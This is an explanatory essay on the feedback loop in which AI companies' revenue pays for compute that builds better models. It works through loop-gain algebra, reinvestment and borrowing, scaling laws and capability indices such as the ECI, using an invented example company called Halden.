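# The feedback loop between AI capability, revenue and compute before broad automation

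## What the loop is and the terms it needs

The revenue loop is the cycle in which an AI company's better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the company uses that computing power to build even better models. Some version of it exists at any company that builds advanced AI models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The industry calls the computing power "compute", which includes specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need.

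The strength of the loop matters most in the years before broad automation, the state in which AI can do most economically valuable human tasks at competitive cost. Until then, people do most of the work, and an AI company's revenue comes from what firms and households choose to spend on a tool. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical chip after broad automation that costs about $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour by doing a knowledge worker's job. Almost any loop would look strong with margins like that, but it is much less obvious how strong the loop is before broad automation.

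### Once round the loop

The loop has four links: compute to capability, capability to revenue, revenue to money for compute, and money to working compute. An invented company, Halden, with invented numbers, can illustrate one pass through the loop.

Halden spends $10 billion a year on compute. About $0.6 billion of that is training compute, which makes the model Halden will release. Another $5.4 billion is experiment compute, for test runs that try out research ideas and never reach a customer. The remaining $4 billion is inference compute, which runs finished models, mostly to answer paying customers. (Halden's own researchers use some too. That part belongs to the research loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research.)

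It is realistic for experiments to use far more compute than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The share used for inference is less certain. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly half of all AI chips, whereas Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, so chips that are serving customers aren't available for developing its next model.

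Halden's new model beats its old one because more chips went into it and because the experiments turned up better algorithms. Effective compute combines both into one measure by multiplying physical training compute by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, which is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, a training run on the same chips a year later counts as three times as large. This calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that recent algorithms help large runs more than small ones. A company that stopped buying chips might then find its algorithmic gains worth less than the formula implies.

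Inference shows a similar gap between growth in chips and growth in what they can do. According to a November 2026 headline on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also publishes the usual measure of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. To predict such gains, researchers fit scaling laws, which give a model's error or score as a function of its training compute.

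Next, Halden has to sell the better model. Its customers give the model longer jobs, new customers sign up, and revenue rises from $12 billion to $18 billion a year. But a rival might release an equally good model and force the price down, or Halden's model might have improved mainly at things few people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Progress in narrow capabilities need not bring much progress in broad ones.

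AI companies often announce their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a period, and the two can differ widely when a company is growing quickly. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts its booked revenue for that whole year at $4.6 billion. Comparing a December run rate with a full year's compute bill would therefore make the company look much better able to pay for its chips than it was. Run rate also has no standard definition, and some companies annualise recent bookings instead of recent revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary.

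Halden now spends 60% of its $18 billion revenue, or $10.8 billion, on compute. That 60% is its reinvestment share, the part of a company's revenue that it spends on compute. The share excludes compute paid for by investors or lenders, because outside money can keep compute growing when the loop is weak. A year earlier, the same 60% of $12 billion would have given Halden only $7.2 billion, and investors covered the other $2.8 billion of its compute budget.

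AI companies and outside observers disagree about how much of the companies' growth pays for itself. Business Chief's *Open AI CFO* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describing a model in which growth is "earned, not subsidised". Cunningham and colleagues write that outside investment finances most of what AI labs spend, and that investors' expectations drive the labs' budgets more than current revenue does. Friar's later essay for OpenAI, *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for growth, which seems closer to Cunningham and colleagues' account. Anthropic may be a different case, since it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

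Finally, Halden has to turn its $10.8 billion into working chips. The build lag is the time between committing money to compute and earning revenue from the better model it makes possible. It includes the wait for data centres and hardware, then the training run, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates takes about three months. The hardware is usually the slow part. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. So the money in one year's accounts mostly affects a later year's models, and a company has to guess what its customers will want by then.

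### Loop gain

Halden's compute budget grew 8%, from $10 billion to $10.8 billion. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because the algorithms got better or because more businesses had got used to the product. Measuring the strength of the loop therefore requires comparing the growth with what would have happened without the loop.

Suppose Halden had started with 1% more compute, $10.1 billion instead of $10 billion, with everything else the same. Its model would have been slightly better and it could have served slightly more customers. Say its revenue would have been $18.13 billion, about 0.7% more. With the reinvestment share still at 60%, the next compute budget would also have been 0.7% larger. The loop gain is the percentage by which next round's compute rises when this round's compute is 1% higher, so Halden's loop gain is 0.7.

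Economists call this kind of measure an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other things held fixed. When the reinvestment share is constant, the loop gain is the elasticity of revenue to compute. Cunningham and colleagues split such loops into links, give each link an elasticity, and multiply the elasticities.

The ECI has no natural zero, so "1% more capable" means little until someone chooses a scale. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the score, so that each extra point is the same proportional increase in capability. A different scale would change the elasticity of capability to compute, but it would also change the elasticity of revenue to capability in the opposite direction, leaving their product the same. One can therefore estimate the loop gain without settling what intelligence is or how to measure it.

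The definition of elasticity uses the word "caused" because revenue can grow alongside compute without growing because of it. Friar (2026) claims in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025. But a company that foresees strong demand will order chips to meet it, and then both rise even if an extra chip would have added very little revenue. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster growth in those years. She may well be right, especially if OpenAI was turning customers away for lack of chips, but the matching curves can't establish it.

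### Where the idea came from

The research loop is the older idea. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine might help to make up its own programs, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Neither account involves money. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of the subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on AI and economic growth, and to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that focused on compute.

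Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (March 2025) gives a reason to think that spending on compute might bring more than proportional returns. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. With twice the compute, it can run twice as many copies and also double its training compute, so that each copy does more work per chip. Output is proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *I* is inference compute, *T* is training compute, and *c* measures how much inference compute a company can save by training more. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests a *c* of around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is exactly 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

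It would be a mistake to use that as a loop gain of 2, because output here means work done, not revenue. The argument leaves out prices, and if the price of the work falls, four times as much work earns less than four times the revenue. OpenAI cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026. Epoch AI also expects the tradeoff between training and inference to hold only over a limited range.

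Later the same month Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, described three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion: AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI with robots that builds more chips. All three work by replacing human labour with AI labour. The revenue loop can operate now because it doesn't depend on that replacement, only on customers who will pay more for a better product.

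80,000 Hours connected the returns argument to the companies' finances. In its account, more chips generate more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the AI better. The essay is mainly about a future "digital worker", but its author thinks the process has already begun, because the leading companies' compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. A loop gain above 1 would make revenue grow faster than compute, but the same pattern would appear with a lower gain if better algorithms and wider adoption were also raising revenue.

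In January 2026, Friar described the loop as the way OpenAI works: "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." She added that the cycle "compounds". As the finance chief of a company that raises a great deal of money, she has good reason to make the loop sound powerful. But compounding doesn't imply that the growth rate rises, since savings at a fixed rate of interest also compound and grow by the same percentage every year.

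The most careful statement of the loop so far is a September 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which better AI raises output and the output finances more compute. They point out that "output" can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. They write that the company-level effects are "self-evidently already occurring" and might speed up AI progress without any large effect on the wider economy. The company-level version assumes that a growing firm can buy more chips without raising chip prices much. That assumption is less safe than it was a few years ago, now that Anthropic alone has signed up for roughly $800 billion of future capacity, by Tom's Hardware's count.

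### Growth, acceleration and self-sustaining acceleration

Hardly anybody disputes that the loop exists, but people disagree about whether it makes growth faster, holds it steady or lets it slow down. An 80,000 Hours essay argues that growth gets faster because each doubling of revenue buys more than twice the computing power, which then earns more than twice the revenue, at least until other limits bind. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* extends a steady trend, in which AI companies' revenue triples every year and passes hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The same 80,000 Hours essay also sketches a future in which progress gradually slows after 2028 because compute gets increasingly hard to scale up.

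Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims about revenue as one: that it is growing fast, that its growth is speeding up, and that its growth would keep speeding up with no outside input.

Fast growth is easy to document, but it is little evidence for or against the other two claims. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a market-data firm. That is a sharp slowdown, though at 47% a quarter revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, so it would be rash to read much into one change of pace. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, which is closer to fast growth at a steady pace. With a loop gain of 0.7 and no other source of growth, Halden's 8% rise in compute would be followed by rises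 of about 5.5% and then 3.8%.

Acceleration means the growth rate itself rises. If Anthropic's quarterly growth went from 47% to 60% and then 80%, that would be acceleration, but the loop might have contributed little to it. Other factors also help AI companies grow. Headcounts at the leading labs have been growing two- to threefold a year, investors have supplied money well ahead of revenue, and chips get about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. A surge in any of these could speed up growth for a while, even in a company whose loop gain was well below 1.

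Self-sustaining acceleration, the strongest of the claims, means growth that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour. Cunningham and colleagues count training compute among those outside inputs in their basic definition. Once revenue buys the compute, it becomes part of the loop, and the test is whether a company's growth rate would still climb if its staff and outside funding stopped growing. No AI company has been in that position, so the question has to be answered by estimating the loop gain, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

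Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough calibration and conclude that feedback loops are not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. But the calculation covers only AI's contribution to AI research. They leave out the revenue loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and they leave an estimate that includes those loops to future work.

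## When a feedback loop accelerates, holds its pace or fades

A little algebra shows why the threshold for the loop gain is 1. Write *C* for a company's compute, *R* for its revenue and θ (the Greek letter theta) for its loop gain, and suppose that

*R* = *A* × *C*<sup>θ</sup>

Under this rule, 1% more compute brings in about θ% more revenue, however large the company is. *A* includes everything else that affects revenue, such as the quality of rival models and the number of businesses that have got used to the product. The company spends a fixed share *s* of its revenue on compute, at a price of *p* per unit. The effect of that spending depends on whether the company rents or owns its compute.

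### Rented compute

A company that rents has to pay for all its chips again every round, so this round's revenue sets the whole of next round's compute:

*C*<sub>next</sub> = (*s* × *A* / *p*) × *C*<sup>θ</sup>

As long as *s*, *A* and *p* don't change, a company that doubled its compute in one round will multiply it by 2<sup>θ</sup> in the next. With θ = 0.5, its compute then grows by 41%, 19% and 9% in successive rounds, and never exceeds four times what it was before the doubling. With θ = 1, its compute doubles every round. With θ = 1.2, its compute multiplies by 2.3, then 2.7, then 3.3.

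A gain above 1 magnifies decline as well as growth. Suppose Halden, the invented company with $18 billion of revenue and a 60% reinvestment share, had been spending $12 billion on compute, partly with investors' money, and the investors stopped investing. Its own $10.8 billion would buy 10% less compute. With a gain of 1.2, compute would then fall by another 12%, and after that by about 14%.

### Owned compute

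An owner pays for a chip once and keeps it, so revenue pays for additions to the stock:

new compute = (*s* × *A* / *p*) × *C*<sup>θ</sup>

Dividing both sides by *C* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *C*<sup>θ−1</sup>. If θ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock grows, but it never reaches zero because the old chips keep earning while the company adds new ones. With θ = 0.5, compute eventually grows roughly with the square of time. If θ is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if θ is above 1, it rises.

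The table shows the factor by which compute grows each year for a company whose compute doubles in the first year, if prices, the reinvestment share and the market stay the same.

| Loop gain θ | Compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rented | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | owned | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | either | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | rented | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
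| 1.2 | owned | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Owning chips makes every change more gradual but leaves the threshold at 1. (Strictly, θ here is the response of an owner's purchases. The response of its whole stock lies between θ and 1, because it still has last year's chips.) Real chips also wear out or go out of date. If a fixed fraction of them does so every year, an owner with a gain below 1 eventually spends its whole compute budget on replacements. Its compute then levels off like that of a renter, who in effect owns chips that last a single round.

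The equation for owned compute has the same form as one for AI research in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In both, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to some power of its own level. When the power is above 1 and growth is continuous, the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. For a company with a gain of 1.2 that starts by adding compute at a rate of 100% a year, that date would be five years away. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to do this, and he shows that the infinity depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the same company bought compute once a year, it would have about 76 times its original amount after five years. Its growth would be faster than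 exponential, but its compute would remain finite. A revenue loop with a gain above 1 seems likely to behave this way, since a company has to wait for data centres and electricity.

### Why a gain below 1 still matters

So far *A* and *p* have stayed the same, but chips get cheaper and algorithms get better whether or not any one company reinvests its revenue. Let *x* be the log growth of rented compute in a round, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies. Let *g* be the log improvement from cheaper chips and better algorithms, with compute measured so that a better algorithm counts as more of it. Taking logarithms of the equation for rented compute, and subtracting one round from the next, gives

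*x*<sub>next</sub> = θ*x* + *g*

If θ is below 1, growth settles at the value of *x* that reproduces itself:

*x* = *g* / (1 − θ)

Suppose θ is 0.5, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, and nothing else improves. A company that has just tripled its compute will multiply it by √3 × 1.4, or about 2.4, the next year. That factor falls to 2.2 and then 2.1 in the following two years, and approaches 1.4², or about 2. For a company that owns its compute, the factor falls towards the same limit more slowly, from 3 to 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3.

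The loop in this example is too weak to sustain growth by itself, but it speeds growth up considerably. With a flat budget, cheaper chips alone would multiply the company's compute by 1.4 a year. With the loop, compute is multiplied by almost 2 a year, because each year's extra compute brings in extra revenue. Measured in logarithms, the loop doubles the effect of cheaper chips, and in general it multiplies the effect of outside trends by 1/(1 − θ).

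The figure of 1.4 is somewhat cautious. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. With θ still at 0.5, the central estimate would give a steady rate of 2.2 times a year, and the ends of the interval would give about 1.8 and 2.8. Most of the money spent on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. That margin makes compute more expensive every year, but it alters *g* only if it changes.

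The result depends much more on θ. With chips 1.4 times cheaper per unit each year, a gain of 0.7 leads to steady growth of about 3.1 times a year, and a gain of 0.8 leads to 5.4. A gain of 0.9 leads to 29, which no company could keep up for long. Reaching that rate would also take a long time, because each round closes only a tenth of the gap (in logs) between current growth and the steady rate.

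Whether a company's growth is about to slow therefore depends on a break-even gain that can be below 1. For a company that is tripling its compute every year while chips get 1.4 times cheaper, the break-even gain is about 0.69. With a gain of 0.5 its growth slows, as above. With a gain of 0.8 its growth speeds up, from 3 times a year to 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0. This acceleration is real but not self-sustaining, because growth would start to fade the next year if chips stopped getting cheaper.

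*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) takes a similar view of the research loop. In its model, improvements amplify one another when the feedback is stronger than the rate at which progress gets harder. Extra money, compute or research effort speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily move the system across that threshold. Progress can therefore be rapid even when the feedback is weak, and a loop that has only just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary acceleration. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve can't be used to tell which kind of growth is happening, and the same is true of a steep revenue curve.

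Better algorithms are harder to account for than cheaper chips, and the worked example left them out. If algorithms improved threefold a year and each improvement earned as much as an equal increase in chips, then with θ = 0.5 growth in the company's physical compute would settle at 5.9-fold a year, compared with 2-fold in the example. Chip supply couldn't sustain that for long. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. A company that started by buying a tenth of those chips and grew 5.9-fold a year would need more than the whole supply within three years.

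The assumption about earnings is probably the weak point. If every leading lab finds similar improvements at about the same time, competition passes much of the benefit to customers as lower prices, and no lab's revenue rises by much. Rivals' progress can also make a company's existing model worth less, which lowers *A*. So the right value of *g* may be far smaller than the technical improvement, and in a bad year for the company it could even be smaller than the gain from cheaper chips.

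### Multiplying the links

A single number for θ hides several steps. The rule that Cunningham and colleagues use, that a loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, shows what each step contributes. Their economic loop through training compute runs from capability to output, from output to purchases of new training compute, from those purchases to the total stock, and from the stock back to capability. With "output" read as one firm's revenue, this is the revenue loop. For the part of it that runs through training,

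θ = (elasticity of capability to training compute) × (elasticity of revenue to capability) × (elasticity of compute purchases to revenue)

Suppose that 1% more training compute made Halden's model 0.35% more capable, that a 1% more capable model earned 2% more revenue, and that 1% more revenue bought 1% more compute. The gain would be 0.35 × 2 × 1 = 0.7. A high elasticity can make up for a low one, but if any elasticity is zero, the gain is zero and there is no feedback. If a model improved every year but only in ways that no customer would pay for, θ would be zero, however steep the model's scaling law.

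When a loop has parallel branches, the effects are multiplied along each branch and the results are added. Cunningham and colleagues include a branch for data, because revenue can also pay for better training data. In their diagram inference compute goes into research, but an AI company also uses it to serve customers, and serving more of them brings in revenue even if the model stays the same. The loop for an AI company should therefore probably include a serving branch too. Halden's 0.7 might consist of 0.4 from a better model and 0.3 from serving more people. The contribution from serving is large if the company is turning customers away and almost zero if it has idle chips.

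Cunningham and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the branches through training compute and data added up to more than 1, they would produce acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research. A weaker revenue loop could still contribute to acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

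#### When money and compute don't rise together

Cunningham and colleagues set the last elasticity in the product to 1. They assume that 1% more output leads to 1% more new compute of each kind, including training and experiment compute. They call this "Solow-like", after the economist Robert Solow, in whose growth model a country invests a constant share of its output. The assumption holds for a company if its reinvestment share, its split between kinds of compute and the price it pays for compute all stay the same as it grows.

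Borrowing can raise or lower the loop gain. If Halden adds a fixed $3 billion a year of borrowed money to the $10.8 billion from its own revenue, it spends $13.8 billion, but a 1% rise in revenue adds only $108 million to that, or 0.78%. The loop gain falls from 0.7 to 0.55. The loan gives Halden more compute but weakens the loop, because a smaller share of its budget now depends on how well its models sell. If lenders instead offer a fixed multiple of revenue, the gain stays at 0.7. If they become more willing to lend as the company grows, so that 1% more revenue attracts 2% more outside money, the gain rises to 0.85.

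A company can't count on that last case for long, since lenders expect to be paid and usually want some security. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) assumes that a company can raise outside money only up to a fixed multiple of its capital, and at a cost. Borrowing then adds a constant amount to the growth rate. For example, a company that could raise 50 cents a year for every dollar of capital, at a cost of 10% of the amount raised, would grow 45 percentage points faster, but its growth wouldn't keep speeding up.

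Jafari and colleagues conclude that capital grows at most exponentially in the long run, which means that finance can speed up growth but can't by itself make it explosive. This seems right about debt, but the general conclusion also assumes that profit rises less than proportionally with capital, which comes close to assuming a gain below 1 from the start. Someone who accepts the train-once, run-many argument for increasing returns would reject that premise.

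Cunningham and colleagues also suggest reading "output" more broadly, as a lab's whole budget, whether it comes from sales or fundraising. That loop could be much stronger than the revenue loop while investors are optimistic, but it would be a poor guide to what happens once their optimism fades.

Rising prices can also keep compute from growing one-for-one with capital. Jafari and colleagues assume that each unit of compute gets more expensive as total orders rise and as companies build faster. If 1% more orders raised the price by 0.25%, 1% more money would buy only 0.8% more compute, and a loop gain of 1.1 would fall to 0.88. A small buyer expanding alone hardly affects the price, but when all the large AI companies expand together, each faces the full increase.

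### Why the gain can change

The power law at the start of this section uses a constant θ for convenience, but θ is unlikely to stay constant for long. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a loop can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at one time and fail to meet it later. They call the result a "growth spurt".

One reason is that customers' budgets are finite. Suppose revenue follows a logistic S-curve, rising steeply at first and then flattening out below a ceiling. The loop gain is then its starting value multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. If a company starts with a gain of 1.2, its gain is still 1.08 when revenue reaches a tenth of the ceiling, but it drops below 1 after a sixth and is 0.6 at half. The self-sustaining phase would therefore end long before the market was saturated, with five-sixths of it still unclaimed.

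Uneven progress can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two necessary parts, where AI improves only one. Their example concerns algorithms, but the same thing can happen to a customer. If a software project takes equal amounts of time to write and to review, doubling the speed of writing cuts the total time by a quarter, and writing the code instantly would cut it by only half. After the first few improvements, a customer has little reason to pay for faster writing. If a later model became good at reviewing, revenue might respond to compute again and a new spurt could begin. A low estimate of the gain in one year therefore doesn't rule out a higher one later.

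Research may also get harder. Burtsev models a field with a limited stock of opportunities, in which each step towards the limit makes the next one less productive. A self-amplifying loop in such a field eventually stops amplifying, even if the feedback from AI stays as strong as ever. He notes that a major scientific or architectural advance could move the limit further out. For the revenue loop, the equivalent would be a scaling law that flattened out, so that extra training compute added less and less capability.

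These changes may not be visible when they happen. Suppose a company is tripling its compute each year while its loop gain drifts down from 1.2. Once the gain falls below 1, the company can no longer accelerate without outside help, but its growth will keep speeding up if chips are still getting 1.4 times cheaper each year. The growth rate peaks only when the gain θ has fallen to 1 − *g*/*x*, which is about 0.79 for a company growing fivefold a year by then.

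## What more compute buys in model capability

Researchers have measured the link from compute to capability more carefully than any other part of the revenue loop. Most measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. The model's error at this task, called the loss, is lower when the model assigns more probability to the text that actually comes next. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, and the curve describing this fall is the best-known scaling law.

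### How error falls with compute

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *A* is a constant. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect model couldn't predict exactly what a person would write next. The rest of the loss is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

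OpenAI published a fit for language models in 2020. It had no floor on the loss, and its exponent for compute was only 0.050, so doubling the compute cut the loss by about 3%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the law was influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, not because of its small exponents. A company could therefore use cheap models to predict how an expensive one would perform.

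That fit is now history. The Chinchilla study of 2022 included a floor and gave model size and training data separate exponents, which *Predict before you train* (2026) reports as 0.34 and 0.28. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so a company that splits its compute well between the two gets

α = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error, and about 90 times the compute halves it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.1, of which 1.7 is irreducible. Using 90 times the compute would lower the loss to 1.9, and using 8,100 times would lower it to 1.8.

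These curves are observed patterns that could break down at larger scales. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and unreliable when researchers fit them to small models. The floor is also hard to estimate. *Predict before you train* fits the Chinchilla formula to models of particle physics, and its data are consistent with a floor anywhere from 0 to about 0.2.

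### From error to capability scores

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains how a small exponent for loss can produce a steady climb on benchmarks. Suppose a model must get every word right in an answer *T* words long. If *L* is the reducible error per word, the chance of a fully correct answer is about *e*<sup>−*LT*</sup>. When that chance is high, the chance of a wrong answer is close to *L* × *T*, so it falls in proportion to the reducible error.

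Halving the share of wrong answers then takes the same multiple of compute each time, about 90 with the Chinchilla exponent. Going from 10% wrong to 5% takes about 90 times as much compute, and so does going from 2% to 1%, although the first raises the score by five percentage points and the second by only one. The raw score flattens out as it approaches 100%, but the number of halvings rises steadily with the logarithm of compute.

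Capability indices are designed to undo this flattening. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score rises along an S-curve as that difference grows. Near the top of the curve, each halving of the error rate corresponds to about the same gain in capability.

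Ho and colleagues compared capability with training compute inside three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share a training recipe, so compute explains most of the differences between them. On average, capability rose by 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute (0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm). GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have scores both in these units and in ECI points, and using those scores to convert gives roughly 10 ECI points per tenfold increase. Estimates for the three families range from about 7 to 13 points, and each family has only four models, so the average could easily be off by a few points.

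Better algorithms also raise the score, so the rule applies to effective compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. If a leading company also uses four times as much training compute each year, its effective compute grows 24-fold, which should add about 14 points. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Both figures come from much the same benchmark data, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. On these numbers, extra chips account directly for about 6 of the 14 points.

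### The argument that the loop limits itself

Scores that rise by a fixed amount each time compute multiplies suggest a simple argument that the revenue loop must run down:

1. Capability grows with the logarithm of compute.
2. Revenue is proportional to capability.
3. So each further step of revenue costs a multiple of the last.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and earns $10 billion, and every 10 ECI points add another $10 billion of revenue. (The ECI has no true zero, so "proportional" has to mean a fixed number of dollars per point.) The company must spend $10 billion on training to earn $20 billion, and $100 billion to earn $30 billion. Its loop gain through training falls from 0.43 to 0.22 and then 0.14. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would help, but percentage growth would still slow. If together they made a dollar of training worth 4.2 times as much each year,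 revenue on a flat budget would rise by about $6 billion a year, which is 62% growth at first but only about 20% once revenue reaches $30 billion.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest case for the premise about capability in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He begins with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Accuracy on a hard mathematics test rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a clear improvement on their predecessor, and each took about 70 times as much compute.

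Ord also uses the 2020 scaling law to work out how the compute required grows with accuracy. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, compute rises with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. In his view, better algorithms divide the compute required by a constant but don't change the exponent.

The million-fold figure now looks too pessimistic. Once the floor on error is subtracted, the Chinchilla exponent is three times the one from 2020. Ord regards the Chinchilla results as even worse than the 2020 law because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a floor produces exactly that kind of bend. Fogelson and colleagues also cite recent work in which much of the progress in algorithms raises the exponent itself. Ord's broader point still holds, because needing 90 times the compute to halve the error above the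 floor is a poor return.

But he doesn't fully accept the self-limiting argument. He writes that financial returns might rise very quickly with the technical quality of AI, perhaps even faster than the resources put in. That would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. They could continue until they ran short of something money can't readily buy, such as electricity, chips or training data.

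Ord doubts that the matching growth of OpenAI's compute and revenue shows returns like these. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he writes that if compute caused the revenue, the exponent linking them would be almost exactly 1. He finds that implausible for a relationship that depends on customers, competitors and changing training methods, and thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also contrasts the exponent of 1 with the 0.05 in the 2020 law, but this is a weak argument because the two exponents describe different quantities. If every 10% cut in reducible error doubled a company's revenue, revenue would rise about one-for-one with compute even if error fell as slowly as the Chinchilla curve predicts.

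### Capability has no natural unit

Capability grows with the logarithm of compute when measured in ECI points, but follows a power law when measured by time horizon, a popular alternative devised by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ten times the training compute adds about 10 points, and therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 4. A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, gives a similar figure. These two multiples imply power-law exponents of about 0.6 and 0.7.

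*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the ECI and task length show the same progress on different scales, and that neither scale is the true one. Steps on the ECI are equal only because its designers assumed an S-curve of a particular shape, and other shapes fit the benchmark data just as well. If task length measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

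The right scale for measuring capability may depend on the customer. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. For that engineer, the best possible result is 100%, and each improvement matters less than the last. The second wants to delegate the longest job the agent can finish with tolerable reliability, and that length has no upper limit. If a job consists of independent steps and the agent fails 1% of them, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. Halving the failure rate raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of job the second engineer can delegate, to about 138 steps.

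This model explains why task length should follow a power law, but not the size of the effect. With the Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute would let AI complete tasks only 1.4 times as long, rather than the four or five times estimated above. Perhaps errors in practical work fall faster with compute than errors in predicting text, or perhaps some of the gains attributed to compute came from better training methods.

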